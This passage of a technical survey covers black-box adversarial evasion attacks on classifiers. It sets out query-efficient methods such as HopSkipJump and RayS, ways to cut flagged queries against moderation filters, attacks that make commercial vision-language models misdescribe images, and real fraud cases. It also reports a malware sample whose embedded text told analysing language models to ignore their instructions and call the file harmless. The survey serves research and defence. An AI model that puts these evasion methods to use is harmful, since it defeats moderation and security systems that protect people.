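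Most of those 1.2 million queries went into making an already small change smaller. In one example, the attack started with a picture of a Dalmatian and gradually made it more like a picture of a cat. After about 10,000 queries, people would see only the cat, but the network still classified the image as a Dalmatian.

Brendel and colleagues also tested their attack on two image-recognition services sold by Clarifai, one for brands and one for celebrities, using only the name that each service returned. Both were harder to fool than the research networks, and some of the altered pictures had slightly visible noise.

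Defensive distillation, a training method, had cut the success of gradient attacks from nearly 100% to 0.5%, but only by flattening the gradients. The Boundary Attack does not use gradients, so it still worked on distilled networks. Compared with undistilled networks, it needed changes of similar size on handwritten digits and somewhat larger ones on small photographs.

#### Estimating the slope from labels

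Chen, Jordan and Wainwright replaced the random steps with an estimate of the boundary's slope, in an attack that they describe in *HopSkipJumpAttack* (2019). The attacker finds a boundary point z by bisection and tests n inputs around it. The estimate is

v = (1/n) · Σ φ(z + δuᵢ) · uᵢ

where φ is +1 if the target flags the input and −1 if it doesn't, and δ is a small distance. The average points towards the flagged side, so the attacker moves the other way. *Back in Black* (2021) describes a correction for the case where z isn't exactly on the boundary and most of the labels therefore agree.

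On the toy filter, z is (2/3, 1, 2/3). Suppose the attacker tests the directions (1, 1, 1), (1, −1, 1) and (−1, 1, 1). The filter flags the first two inputs and passes the third, so the attacker reverses the third direction and adds the three, which gives (3, −1, 1). The cosine between this sum and the true weights is 0.98, even though the attacker has seen only three labels.

The attacker then takes a step of 0.15 × (−3, 1, −1) away from the flagged side and arrives at about (0.22, 1.15, 0.52). This input passes by a wide margin, with a score of −1.2, but is far from the original. The attacker bisects again, between this input and (1, 1, 1), and finds a boundary point near (0.64, 1.07, 0.78). After 24 queries in all, the distance to the original has fallen from 0.47 to 0.42, close to the minimum of 0.41.

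HopSkipJump repeats these three operations, starting each round from a better boundary point. According to *PopSkipJump* (2021), the number of test inputs in round t is proportional to √t, because later rounds need a more accurate slope, and the attacker first tries a step equal to the current distance from the original divided by √t. If that step lands on the flagged side, the attacker shortens it. According to *Back in Black*, HopSkipJump succeeds more often than the Boundary Attack and finds smaller changes.

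Ilyas and colleagues built a substitute score from labels by adding random noise to an input many times and counting how often the wanted label appeared. The count works as a score because noise changes the label more often when the input is near the boundary of the wanted region than when it is well inside. Each score took 50 queries and each gradient estimate needed 50 scores, so one estimate took 2,500 queries. The attack succeeded on 90 of 100 photographs, with a median of 2.7 million queries, over 200 times as many as with full scores.

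### From a million queries to a few dozen

Later label-based attacks need ten to a thousand times fewer queries than the first ones, according to *Rewriting the Budget* (2025). Part of the reduction comes from estimating the slope better. For max-norm budgets, much of the rest came from searching directly for the sign of each feature's change instead of estimating the slope.

The RayS attack starts with a direction that has a plus sign for every feature and measures how far the input must move in that direction to reach the boundary. It then flips the signs of half the features, then a quarter, then an eighth, and keeps each flip that shortens the distance. On the toy filter, moving in the direction (+, +, +) never reaches the boundary. Flipping the first sign gives a distance of 0.5, and also flipping the third reduces it to 0.25.

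RayS runs a bisection for every set of signs it tries. *ADBA* (2024) avoids most of these bisections by comparing two candidates at the same distance. At a distance of 0.4, the toy filter passes the input with signs (−, +, −) and flags the one with (−, −, −), so the attacker learns that the first candidate is better from two queries instead of about twenty.

Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Low-Cost Hard-Label Adversarial Attack with Theoretical Foundations*, made two further changes. Their method chooses the first set of signs from the photograph, without any queries. It adds random patterns whose strength at each scale, from coarse to fine, matches the variation in the photograph, because networks tend to be most sensitive to those patterns. On one standard network, the starting direction reached the boundary at an average distance of 0.078, compared with 0.354 for ADBA's.

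They also flip neighbouring pixels with the same sign as a unit. This reduces the search from about 150,000 values to between 6,000 and 20,000 units, depending on the size of the blocks. Liu and colleagues tested the attacks on 200 photographs with a budget of 0.05 and counted any wrong label as a success:

| Attack | Success within 50 queries | Success within 3,000 queries | Average queries | Median queries |
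|---|---|---|---|---|
| HopSkipJump | 6% | 23% | 352 | 150 |
| RayS | 16.5% | 97.5% | 431 | 252 |
| ADBA | 22.5% | 99% | 236 | 100 |
| Liu and colleagues | 55% | 100% | 180 | 39 |

The averages and medians cover only attacks that succeeded within the 3,000-query limit. The average of 180 queries is well above the median of 39 because a few difficult photographs account for most of the queries. A version of the attack with the block size fixed in advance fooled the network on 20.5% of photographs within five queries.

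The ratio of the Boundary Attack's 1.2 million queries to 180 is a misleading measure of progress, because the 1.2 million queries were needed to find nearly the smallest possible change, while the 180 were needed only to find a change within a fixed budget. The table compares the attacks more fairly, though it favours methods designed for the max norm. HopSkipJump's version for Euclidean distance might do better under a Euclidean budget.

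Liu and colleagues also attacked four commercial image-labelling services with the same budget. They succeeded in 100% of attacks on Imagga and Google, 90% on Baidu and 75% on Tencent, using about 20 queries on average. Their general definition of success is a changed top label, which is a weak test for services that give several correct labels to one picture, as Amazon's did for the baseball.

Adversarial training, in which the developer trains a network on adversarial examples, made the attack much harder. Within 1,000 queries, the attack succeeded on about half of the photographs against one such network and about a fifth of the smaller images against another. The older RayS came fairly close, at 44.5% and 20.5%, so the newer search methods had a smaller advantage on these networks. Liu and colleagues also report that a version of the attack with added noise evaded Blacklight, a stateful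 detector.

All these figures count every query equally. Debenedetti, Carlini and Tramèr (2023) argue in *Evading Black-box Classifiers Without Breaking Eggs* that flagged queries are worse for an attacker than other queries, so the attack that uses the fewest queries isn't necessarily the best.

### How many queries are enough in theory

A theorem can establish how many queries are enough to attack any model of a certain kind, whereas experiments measure how many an attack took on particular models. In *Adversarial Learning* (2005), Lowd and Meek asked how many queries an attacker needs to find a passing input whose cost is close to the minimum. They proved that for linear classifiers this number grows only polynomially with the number of features, using a method that reconstructs the decision boundary.

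*Near-Optimal Evasion of Convex-Inducing Classifiers* (Nelson, Rubinstein and Huang, 2010) extended the result to classifiers whose flagged region or passing region is convex, meaning that the straight line between any two points in the region stays inside it. Linear classifiers qualify, as do anomaly detectors that flag everything outside a sphere. The longer version, *Query Strategies for Evading Convex-Inducing Classifiers* (2010), appeared in a journal in 2012. According to *A Survey on Resilient Machine Learning* (2017), the number of queries is polynomial in the number of features and in the precision the attacker wants.

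If the flagged region is convex, the attacker can bound the smallest change that evades the target without reconstructing the boundary, which is hard for general convex regions. Suppose the size of a change is the sum of the absolute changes to all the features. The attacker tests each input that changes a single feature by c, either up or down. If the target flags all of them, it must also flag everything between them, which includes every input with a total change of c or less. If one passes, the smallest change that evades the target is at most c.

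With the toy filter at (1, 1, 1), this takes six queries for each value of c. At c = 0.4, the filter flags all six inputs, so no change that small can work. At c = 0.6, the input (0.4, 1, 1) passes. The minimum therefore lies between 0.4 and 0.6, and bisection on c would find the true value, 0.5.

A polynomial number of queries can still be too many in practice. This method uses 2n queries for each of about ten values of c, so an image with 268,203 features would take more than 5 million queries. The theorems also assume that the classifier doesn't change during the attack and that either its flagged or its passing region is convex, which need not be true of a neural network. The practical attacks need far fewer queries on images than this method would, but they come without a guarantee.

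Liu and colleagues proved a result about sign-searching attacks on neural networks that mainly shows why random search is impractical. For colour images of 32 by 32 pixels, an attacker would need to draw about 15 trillion random sets of signs for an even chance of a cosine of 0.1 with the gradient, under one assumption about a constant in the bound. Searching by blocks avoids this because neighbouring pixels often need the same sign. The search also doesn't need to recover the whole gradient. In earlier experiments they cite, the correct signs for the most important 20% to 30% of pixels were enough to fool networks more than 70% of the time.

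### Noisy and delayed answers

A small amount of noise or rounding can ruin an attack that compares nearly identical scores. Brendel and colleagues note that random elements in a model can severely disrupt score-based attacks for this reason. Ilyas and colleagues changed inputs by σ = 0.001 to estimate gradients. If the toy filter rounded its scores to two decimals, raising x₁ by 0.001 would change the score from 1 to 1.002, but the attacker would still see 1.00. An attacker can use a larger change, such as 0.1, but on a neural network this makes the estimate less accurate because the gradient varies over that distance.

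Noise also harms bisection, since one wrong label sends the search into the wrong half of the interval. If the target answers wrongly 10% of the time, the chance that all ten answers in a ten-step search are correct is 0.9¹⁰, or about 35%. The attacker can repeat each query and take the majority answer. Repeating each query five times raises the chance that all ten majorities are correct to about 92%, but takes 50 queries instead of ten.

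Repeating a query works only if the errors are independent. A system that always gives the same answer to the same input will repeat its mistake, so the attacker has to test slightly different inputs instead. *PopSkipJump* adapts HopSkipJump to classifiers whose answers to the same input vary randomly. For these classifiers, the boundary is the set of inputs that get each of the two answers equally often.

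Delay matters because most attacks choose each query using the answers to earlier ones. A spammer who waits an hour to see whether a test message arrives would need ten hours for one bisection. The spammer can save time by sending several messages at once, but this takes more of them:

| Rounds of waiting | Queries per round | Total queries |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1 | 10 |
| 2 | 31 | 62 |
| 1 | 1,023 | 1,023 |

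All three plans find the boundary to within one part in 1,024. Outside this search, delay slows some attacks more than others. HopSkipJump can send all the test inputs for one slope estimate together, while the Boundary Attack needs an answer after nearly every step. A long delay also gives the operator time to update the model, which may make earlier answers incorrect.

### Surrogates with live corrections

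An attacker who has a surrogate can use it to choose which queries to send to the target. The surrogate may supply a starting point already close to passing, or a more promising search direction than a random one. The attacker then uses the target's answers to correct for the surrogate's mistakes.

The earlier surrogate for the toy filter had the wrong sign on its second weight, which led the attacker to lower all three features. The live filter passed the result only when the change reached 0.5, at (0.5, 0.5, 0.5). The attacker can now test whether each part of the change was necessary. Restoring x₂ to 1 gives (0.5, 1, 0.5), which still passes, so one query shows that lowering x₂ was unnecessary. A bisection with ten more queries reduces the change in x₁ and x₃ from 0.5 to 0.33.

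Live queries can make attacks much more reliable when the attacker wants a particular wrong label. Ilyas and colleagues compare their method with an earlier attack on Clarifai that used several surrogates but no queries. Only 18% of that attack's targeted examples transferred. Liu and colleagues note that attacks combining a surrogate with live queries weaken considerably when the surrogate and the target have very different designs, which is one reason their own method uses no surrogate.

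#### A guarantee with conditions

Chistyakova and Pautov (2026), in *Contract And Conquer*, propose a mixed attack with a proof that it succeeds within a fixed number of rounds. The attacker first labels about 300 images by querying the target, and trains a surrogate on them. Each round then has four steps:

1. The attacker finds an adversarial example for the surrogate with a white-box attack.
2. The attacker sends it to the target and stops if the target mislabels it in the same way.
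3. Otherwise, the attacker adds it to the training data with the target's label, and retrains the surrogate.
4. The attacker restricts the next search to a smaller region around the failed example.

The proof relies on successive examples getting closer together. Eventually two are so close that the surrogate must give both the same label. The surrogate gives the newer example a wrong label, so it must give the earlier one that wrong label too. Since the surrogate has already learned the target's label for the earlier example, the target must also have mislabelled it, so the attack had already succeeded.

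Let δ be the initial budget, t the factor by which the region shrinks, γ a limit on how fast the surrogate's output can change, and ε half the minimum margin by which its chosen label beats the others on the training data. The attack succeeds by round n − 1 once

tⁿ⁻¹ ≤ ε / (δγ)

In the experiments, t was 0.99 and δ was 0.125. If ε/γ were 0.01, for example, this would take 252 rounds.

The guarantee requires that the surrogate match the target on every queried input with the required margin, that its gradients have a limit, and that the white-box attack find an adversarial example for the surrogate in every round. Chistyakova and Pautov consider these assumptions mild and say that an attacker can check the first and third in practice.

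The guarantee depends mainly on the third condition, however. If the target labels every input in the region correctly, a surrogate that has learned this will eventually have no adversarial example left in the shrunken region, and the condition fails. The theorem therefore guarantees that the attack will either find an adversarial example or reach a point where the surrogate can no longer be attacked, but not that every black-box model has an adversarial example within the budget. Chistyakova and Pautov propose relaxing this condition in future work.

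In their tests on 100 photographs, the attack always succeeded, using about 488 queries on average. The mean change was 0.153 for one network and 0.165 for another, about three times the limit that Liu and colleagues set. HopSkipJump also succeeded on every photograph, as expected for an attack that starts from a mislabelled input and has no fixed limit on the size of the change, but its changes were more than twice as large after the same number of queries.

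#### Zero queries against 800

More live queries don't always make an attack stronger. In *Where Can We Fool the Model's Mind?*, Abdelnaby and Elmahallawy (2026) tried to make three commercial multimodal models describe a picture the attacker chose instead of the one they received. They tested 100 pairs of pictures with a perturbation budget of 16/255.

The VISTA method first finds which parts of a picture a model relies on. The attacker covers 40 patches in turn with grey squares, asks the model three questions about each version, and compares the answers with a description of the uncovered picture. This takes 3 × 40 + 1 = 121 queries, which the attacker can send to the target or to an open model on their own computer. The attacker then alters the picture using the gradients of eight surrogate models, concentrating the changes on the parts that mattered.

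| Attack | Queries to the target per image | GPT-5 | Gemini-3.5-Flash | Claude Sonnet 4.6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AttackVLM, transfer only | 0 | 4% | 1% | 3% |
| AttackVLM with queries | About 800 | 3% | 2% | 0% |
| M-Attack, transfer only | 0 | 96% | 81% | 9% |
| VISTA, questions to an open model | 0 | 93% | 81% | 64% |
| VISTA, questions to the target | 121 | 97% | 85% | 70% |

AttackVLM, an older method, starts from an example made on one surrogate and uses its 800 queries to estimate gradients from the target's answers. A likely reason for its failure is that 800 queries are too few. The pictures have about 150,000 features, so an estimate from 800 random directions would have a cosine similarity of only about 0.07 with the true gradient. VISTA uses its 121 queries only to compare 40 large patches, which is a much smaller problem, and gets the details from the surrogates.

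Querying the target raised VISTA's success by 4 to 6 percentage points, but with only 100 pairs and overlapping confidence intervals, this difference could be chance. Tripling the number of queries to 361 made almost no further difference. Success on Claude Sonnet 4.6 fell from 70% to 19% when the attack did not choose where to alter the picture, but an open model could supply most of the information needed for that choice.

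The success rates also depend on a lenient threshold, so the comparison between methods is more informative than the rates themselves. An AI judge scored how closely the target's description matched the chosen picture, and any score of at least 0.3 counted as a success. At a threshold of 0.5, the rates for the version that queries the target fall to 69%, 59% and 31%.

### Systems that return nothing

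An attacker who gets no answers from the system has to finish the input before sending it, either through a pure transfer attack or by making edits based on general knowledge of what such classifiers look for. Lowd and Meek's spammers without feedback had to add far more words than those with feedback.

Without the live system's answers, an attacker can't tell which of several surrogates is right, but can look for a change that works on all of them. Suppose one surrogate for the toy filter has weights (2, −1, 1) and offset −1, and another has weights (2, 1, 1) and offset −3. An attacker who trusts the first would raise x₂ by 0.3 and lower the other features by 0.3. The resulting input scores −0.2 on the first surrogate but 0.4 on the second. If the attacker instead leaves x₂ alone and lowers the other features by 0.4, the input scores −0.2 on both. This change is slightly larger, but the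 attacker no longer needs to know the sign of the second weight.

Attacks on several surrogates at once do the same with images, since changes on which the models disagree tend to cancel in the average gradient. Abdelnaby and Elmahallawy selected 100 pictures they had made without querying the targets and uploaded them by hand to the three models' ordinary web pages, without knowing how the models' images were processed. The attack succeeded in 92% of cases, compared with an average of 79% in the main experiment, perhaps because of how they selected the pictures. The result still shows that a finished input can survive a company's unknown processing without live testing.

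## What queries cost, and what real attackers do

Most research on online attacks tries to reduce the number of queries. This makes sense if every query costs the attacker the same, as when a cloud service charges a fixed fee per image. But the operator of a moderation system or malware filter treats a user whose uploads are repeatedly blocked very differently from one whose uploads pass.

### A price for getting caught

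Debenedetti and colleagues therefore give the two kinds of query different prices:

cost = Q · c₀ + F · c₁

Q is the total number of queries and F is the number of flagged ones. The base cost c₀ covers things like bandwidth and rate limits. The extra cost c₁ of a flagged query is usually much larger, because the operator may suspend the account or block the sender's internet address. It is still finite, because attackers can buy new accounts.

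Debenedetti and colleagues used this measure to test five existing label-based attacks on photographs from ImageNet, a large public collection. They counted a query as flagged if the network gave it the original photograph's label, since ordinary photographs aren't "bad" in themselves. The table shows the median number of queries each attack needed to reach a median change of 10 in Euclidean distance or 8/255 in the max norm.

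| Distance | Attack | Total queries | Flagged queries | Share flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Euclidean | OPT | 9,731 | 4,975 | 51% |
| Euclidean | Boundary Attack | 4,555 | 3,843 | 84% |
| Euclidean | Sign-OPT | 2,873 | 1,528 | 53% |
| Euclidean | HopSkipJump | 1,752 | 953 | 54% |
| Max norm | HopSkipJump | 3,591 | 1,789 | 50% |
| Max norm | RayS | 328 | 244 | 74% |

About half or more of the queries were flagged in every case, because these attacks test inputs on both sides of the decision boundary.

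If a platform closed each account at its tenth flagged upload, altering a single image under the max norm would use up 179 accounts with HopSkipJump and 25 with RayS. A larger share of RayS's queries are flagged, but it needs far fewer accounts because it makes far fewer queries in total.

Attacks that use scores would probably do worse. They usually start from the original bad input and improve its score step by step, so nearly every query is flagged until the attack succeeds. Debenedetti and colleagues doubt that many security systems would show scores to outsiders anyway.

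A transfer attack makes no flagged queries during its search. But if the attacker trains the surrogate on the target's labels, the training inputs must include some that the target flags. Failed transfer attempts are flagged too. At 7.21%, the lower of the deepfake study's average success rates, an attacker making independent attempts would expect about 13 flagged uploads before the first success. The tasks differ, but this is so far below RayS's 244 that a transfer attack with a poor success rate may still need fewer flagged queries.

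### Finding the boundary without breaking eggs

An attacker can also reduce the number of flagged queries by searching more cautiously. Debenedetti and colleagues took their method from a puzzle in which the task is to find the highest floor of a building from which an egg can be dropped without breaking, while breaking as few eggs as possible. Someone with only one egg has to start at the bottom and go up one floor at a time. In an evasion attack, the ground floor is an input that passes, the top floor is the original bad input, and each flagged query is a broken egg.

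On the toy filter, the attacker can start from (0, 1, 0), which passes, and move towards (1, 1, 1), which doesn't. The boundary is two thirds of the way along. There are three ways to locate it to within about a hundredth of the distance:

| Search | Total queries | Flagged queries |
|---|---|---|
| Bisection | 7 | 3 |
| Steps of a tenth, then steps of a hundredth | 14 | 2 |
| Steps of a hundredth | 67 | 1 |

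With c₀ = 1, the costs are 7 + 3c₁, 14 + 2c₁ and 67 + c₁. Bisection is cheapest when c₁ is below 7, and the slowest search is cheapest when c₁ is above 53.

RayS can sometimes do this search without any flagged queries. It only has to check whether a new direction is clearly better than the old one, so it can stop as soon as the distance to the original falls to 90% of the previous best.

This method works only when an attack measures the distance to the boundary. Many attacks use most of their queries to test random directions once each, and the attacker can't know beforehand which of these queries the target will flag. HopSkipJump uses over 90% of its queries this way. To make it stealthier, Debenedetti and colleagues replaced its slope estimate with the one from OPT, an older attack that measures the distance to the boundary in every direction it tries. OPT's estimate takes more queries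 in total, but each measurement can be made with only one flagged query.

The new versions made 1.5 to 7.3 times fewer flagged queries than the originals. The largest reduction was for OPT, which was inefficient to begin with. Its flagged queries fell to 686, only 1.4 times fewer than the original HopSkipJump makes. RayS's flagged queries fell by a factor of 2.1 to 2.4.

Stealthy attacks reduce flagged queries, but their effect on non-flagged queries depends heavily on the attack. The stealthy RayS made 2.1 to 3.4 times as many non-flagged queries as the original, which is worthwhile if a flagged query is much worse for the attacker than a non-flagged one. A version that combined two step sizes with early stopping reduced flagged queries by a factor of 1.77 and non-flagged ones by 8%, so it beat the original however the two kinds of query are weighted. But the stealthy HopSkipJump made hundreds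 of times as many non-flagged queries, up to about 1,400 times, to reduce flagged queries by a factor of less than two. Debenedetti and colleagues consider their Euclidean attacks probably impractical for this reason.

#### A commercial image filter

They also tested RayS on a commercial filter that rates, from 1 to 5, how likely an image is to contain nudity or other adult content. They counted images rated 4 or 5 as flagged. To avoid collecting explicit pictures, they used 200 ImageNet photographs that another classifier had confidently labelled as unsuitable.

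The filter was harder to fool than the research networks. It accepts only ordinary image files, in which a colour value can't change by less than 1/255, but RayS normally relies on much finer measurements. The attacks therefore needed changes of 32/255, which are noticeable but leave the content recognisable. At that size, the original RayS needed 225 queries, 172 of which were flagged, and the stealthy version needed 311, 79 of which were flagged.

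The operator sells the filter to customers who expect to send it bad images, so nobody penalised the flagged queries. To estimate the penalty elsewhere, Debenedetti and colleagues used Meta's published rule that seven violations lead to a one-day ban on posting. An attacker who switched to a new account after every seven violations would need 25 accounts for the original attack and 12 for the stealthy one.

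One estimate is that on large social networks a flagged query costs 1,000 to 10,000 times as much as an unflagged one. It is based on public rules from 2023, such as Facebook's limit of 1,000 photographs per album and X's limit of 2,400 posts a day. The platforms disclose little about their filtering systems, so a real attacker might lose accounts much sooner.

### When harmless queries add up

Counting only flagged queries assumes that an attacker can make as many non-flagged ones as the search requires. *Rewriting the Budget* gives an example of how this assumption can fail. The stealthy HopSkipJump makes about a million non-flagged queries for every 100 flagged ones. At ten violations per account, the flagged queries use up 10 accounts. But at 2,400 posts per account per day, the non-flagged queries would fill the daily limits of about 400 accounts.

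This assumes the attacker is in a hurry. With ten accounts, the same uploads would take about six weeks, though the operator might retrain the model in the meantime.

*Rewriting the Budget* proposes a search method for when a flagged query costs c times as much as an unflagged one. The attacker tests a point 1/(c + 1) of the way from the passing end of the interval, then repeats this on the remaining interval. If c is 1, this is ordinary bisection. If c is 9, the first test is a tenth of the way along. As c grows, the search approaches the one-egg method, which moves in small steps from the passing end until a query is flagged. When c is 1,000, ordinary bisection costs about 2.5 times as much as the proposed method.

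The method also changes how HopSkipJump estimates the slope. It moves the centre of the tests from the boundary into the passing region. If 90% of the tests then pass, each flagged answer gets a weight of 0.9 and each passing answer a weight of 0.1, so the two groups have equal influence. This keeps HopSkipJump's efficient slope estimate, which the egg-dropping version could not keep.

The two modifications help more when flagged queries cost much more than others. In one set of tests with a fixed total cost, together they reduced HopSkipJump's median Euclidean change only from 2.24 to 2.13 when flagged queries cost twice as much, but from 23.72 to 12.28 when they cost 1,000 times as much. The modified attacks also beat the stealthy HopSkipJump when non-flagged queries were free, the case for which Debenedetti and colleagues had designed it. These tests all used research networks and assumed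 prices, so they compare search methods and don't show that any platform is easy to attack.

The price of accounts may not stop a well-funded attacker. MITRE lists a case from February 2026 in which Anthropic reported that three Chinese AI companies had used about 24,000 accounts to send 16 million queries to its Claude models, or about 670 per account. According to Anthropic, the companies were training their own models on Claude's answers. This was copying rather than evasion, and presumably few of the queries looked harmful individually.

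### The attacker's time

Even a formula with two prices leaves out the attacker's own work. *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients* (Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues, 2022) examines a 2021 contest in which participants tried to get ten phishing pages past seven detectors. The pages had to keep their original appearance, and each detector had to give them a phishing probability below 0.1. The organisers ranked entries by the number of successful evasions and then by the number of queries.

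Four teams achieved all 70 evasions, using 320, 343, 608 and 9,982 queries. The winners, two scientists from Kaspersky, used about half as many queries as the third-placed team but submitted their last attempt on day 42, whereas the third-placed team was one person who had finished by day 12. The fourth-placed team probably automated its attack, so its 9,982 queries may have taken the least human effort.

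The winners had planned to copy the detectors, which takes many queries. When they saw that the leader had made only a few hundred, they used what they knew about how web pages work instead. They spent some of the 42 days waiting to see how others did, so that figure overstates their work. Still, the contest shows that ranking by queries can reward the attack that would take a criminal the most work. A phisher who faces no penalty for queries would probably prefer the fourth-placed method, while one who loses an account for every few flagged pages might prefer the winners'.

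### What outsiders can reach

An attacker also needs a way to send inputs to the model, and often a way to see its answers. In *Towards More Practical Threat Models in Artificial Intelligence Security* (2024), Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues asked 271 people who build or run AI systems what access outsiders had. Only 4.1% said outsiders could both send inputs and obtain the model, as a white-box attack requires. Another 34.6% described a system open to black-box evasion. Almost half said outsiders could not query the model at all.

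Limits on queries tended towards the extremes:

| Queries an outsider can make | Share of respondents | Published black-box attacks that need this many |
|---|---|---|
| None | 36.5% | – |
| Fewer than 100 | 15.5% | 2 |
| 100 to 1,000 | 4.8% | 8 |
| 1,000 to 100,000 | 7.4% | 1 |
| More than 100,000 | 1.1% | 0 |
| Unlimited | 15.6% | – |

The remaining respondents didn't answer. Grosse and colleagues took the numbers in the last column from an earlier survey of 11 attacks, and conclude that researchers concentrate on a range that is rare in practice. But the mismatch is smaller than it looks, because an attack that needs 500 queries also works on a system that allows 100,000. About 24% of respondents allowed at least 1,000 queries, which is enough for most of the published attacks. Newer attacks that often succeed within 50 queries would also work on some of the stricter systems.

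In 7.4% of cases, outsiders could send inputs but saw no outputs, and had no access to the model or its training data. Grosse and colleagues recommend more research on this situation.

The survey covers AI systems in general, and only 13.7% of the respondents worked for cybersecurity companies. Attackers can probably reach a larger share of security classifiers than these averages, because a spam filter has to accept mail from strangers, while a system such as a hospital's internal planning tool may be closed to outsiders. The respondents also reported only the access they knew about, and an operator may not know about leaks like that of Proofpoint's scores.

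#### Assumptions that make an attack easy

Some published attacks give the attacker far more access than a real attacker would have. *Taking off the Rose-Tinted Glasses* (Eykholt, Ahmed and colleagues, 2024) discusses a 2023 attack on software that looks for hospital staff who open patients' records without good reason. The attacker is a doctor or nurse who has the detection model and opens extra records to make the improper access look normal.

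The attack worked best if the attacker knew every access request in the hospital. When the attacker accurately knew 30% of them, the attack hid the improper request 70% of the time, but its success rate for the additional requests fell from 100% to 25%. In the test data, 30% meant nearly 25,000 requests in a week, while a doctor who saw 20 patients a day would observe about 140. Eykholt and colleagues add that medical staff would normally have no access to the detector, and that an insider with enough technical access to get it could probably bypass it altogether.

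They argue that researchers hold defences to a much stricter standard than attacks. A defence has to survive an attacker who knows everything and can query the model without limit, while an attack can assume the attacker starts with privileges that would already be a serious security failure. This is a fair criticism of claims that an attack is practical, but worst-case tests are still useful because a model can leak, as in the Azure exercise.

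### What defenders see

The classifier that researchers attack may also be a small part of the target. Apruzzese and colleagues, one of whom worked for Facebook's parent company, describe how Facebook fights spam in four layers:

1. The first looks for automated activity, such as a script that sends many requests in a short time.
2. The second looks for fake or stolen accounts.
3. The third looks for behaviour unlike that of ordinary users, such as how fast an account acts.
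4. The fourth examines the content itself, for example with a nudity classifier.

Most of the attacks in the previous section target the fourth layer. A program that sends hundreds of slightly different images might never reach it. Blocked users normally can't tell which layer blocked them, and Facebook may remove the post, ban the user, ask for proof that the user is human, or do nothing for a while. The same input can therefore get different responses at different times, and an attacker who treats each response as the classifier's label would often be wrong.

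Apruzzese and colleagues explain why a laboratory attack might fail on Facebook, but not how often, because they don't say how much spam gets past all four layers. Complexity didn't prevent evasion in their second case, a commercial detector that identifies phishing pages by their appearance.

In July 2022, the detector processed hundreds of thousands of pages that imitated the 40 most frequently copied sites. It flagged 9,174 as uncertain and passed them to human analysts. Two of the researchers reviewed about 4,600 of these, stopping when they had found 100 that might be adversarial examples. Most of the other pages they reviewed had been flagged for different reasons, such as a new logo that was missing from the detector's training data.

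The 100 pages used simple tricks, and some used several. The most common were unusual styling of the company's name (25 pages), a blurred logo (23) and cropping (20). Sixteen pages left the name out. Phishers have used such methods for decades to stop software from reading text in images. The researchers found no sign that the attackers had used gradients, though they acknowledge that it is rarely possible to tell from an altered page how it was made.

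According to MITRE's account of the same case, the altered logos fooled the component that compares pages with known brands, but other components flagged the pages, so the phishers did not evade the system as a whole. A researcher who had tested only the first component would have recorded the attack as a success.

Academic research has paid little attention to such cases. Apruzzese and colleagues reviewed 88 papers on attacks and defences published at leading security conferences between 2019 and 2021. Of these, 63% dealt with images and only 5% with malware, phishing or network intrusion. One in five included experiments on a real system.

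### Exercises and crimes

MITRE labels each case in ATLAS as an exercise or an incident. The cases with the best technical evidence about offline and online evasion are exercises, including those against Cylance, Proofpoint, Azure and Kaspersky. They show that skilled people could evade parts of real products, but not that criminals have done so.

Starting in 2018, two people in China used a hijacked camera feed to defeat the face recognition that protected a Shanghai tax system. They set up a shell company, sent false invoices through the system and collected $77 million. Because they faked the source of the images, they didn't need to make subtle changes to the pixels.

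In California, a man filed at least 180 false unemployment claims between October 2020 and December 2021 and received at least $3.4 million. He made fake driving licences with other people's details and photographs of himself in wigs. He wore the matching wig for each selfie that ID.me, an identity-checking company, compared with the licence. The face comparison was arguably correct, since both pictures showed the same man, but the system failed because it accepted the forged licences. A court sentenced him to six years and nine months in prison for this and another fraud.

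Criminals can now buy tools for this kind of fraud. In October 2024, researchers at the security company Cato Networks described ProKYC, which produces fake identity documents and matching deepfake videos. Its sellers market it for passing identity checks at cryptocurrency exchanges and other financial services. MITRE classifies the case as an incident, but its summary gives no count of accounts opened with the tool.

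A case from 2025 is closer to an adversarial example. Researchers at Check Point, another security company, found a malware prototype uploaded to VirusTotal. It contained text telling any language model that analysed the file to ignore its instructions and report that the file was harmless. The text didn't work on the models that Check Point tested. The program was also unfinished, since it displayed the files it collected from a computer but didn't send them anywhere. The prototype is still good evidence that at least one malware author was thinking about AI detectors.

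The people involved in these incidents used disguises, forged documents, replaced video and plain instructions. MITRE mentions neither gradients nor long query searches in its summaries. This fits its grading of methods for crafting adversarial data, in which only manual modification gets the top grade.

### How much the records miss

Apruzzese and colleagues also searched the AI Incident Database, a public collection that then held over 1,600 reports of AI failures. They found two results for "evasion" and six for "adversarial machine learning". So few results do not necessarily mean that such attacks are rare.

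A successful evasion leaves little trace. The classifier labels the input benign, so no alert prompts an investigation. An operator who finds out later has little reason to publish the details, and even a careful investigation may not establish how the attacker found the change that worked. Apruzzese and colleagues concede that the only way to be certain an attacker used gradients would be to ask the attacker.

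Their phishing study has the same problem. It covered only pages that the detector classified with low confidence, so the analysts would not have seen a page it accepted with high confidence. An attacker with a good local copy of the detector would push the score well past the threshold to leave a margin for error. The study was therefore most likely to miss the attacks that most resemble those in research papers.

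This reply shows that incident lists can't put an upper limit on the number of attacks, but it gives no evidence that hidden attacks are common. Many successful attacks are discovered through the harm they do. Victims report stolen passwords, and investigators eventually traced the false unemployment claims. An operator could learn more by collecting phishing pages that its detector confidently passed but victims reported, then checking whether simple tricks explain the detector's mistakes.

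For now, the best reason to think sophisticated attacks are uncommon is that criminals have cheaper options. Konstantin Berlin, head of AI at the security company Sophos, argued in 2022 that a criminal's main expense is building a tool that produces many different attacks without a recognisable pattern, rather than finding an adversarial example. He also asked why defenders should prioritise adversarial examples when so many attacks of more common kinds already got past detection. His argument becomes weaker if such a tool gets cheaper to build or if defenders get better at stopping the simple tricks.

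## Detecting an attack from its sequence of queries

An online attack sends the target many nearly identical inputs. A bisection moves back and forth along one line, and a slope estimate tests dozens of points around a single image. But most customers send largely unrelated images. In stateful detection, the operator keeps a record of earlier queries and looks for this difference.

*Blacklight* (Li, Shan and colleagues, 2020) found that in three attacks on ImageNet photographs, consecutive queries were on average 20 to 380 times closer together than randomly chosen pairs of photographs.

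A stateful detector raises an alarm when two queries are similar, whatever label the target gives them. The stealthy attacks described earlier make many unflagged queries, and each one gives the detector another chance to find a match.

### Comparing queries within one account

Chen, Carlini and Wagner (2019), in *Stateful Detection of Black-Box Adversarial Attacks*, designed a detector for services that require an account. It handles each query in four steps:

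1. A neural network called an encoder turns the image into a list of 256 numbers.
2. The detector finds the 50 stored lists from the same account that are closest to the new one, and averages their distances from it.
3. If the average is below a threshold, the detector raises an alarm and the operator closes the account.
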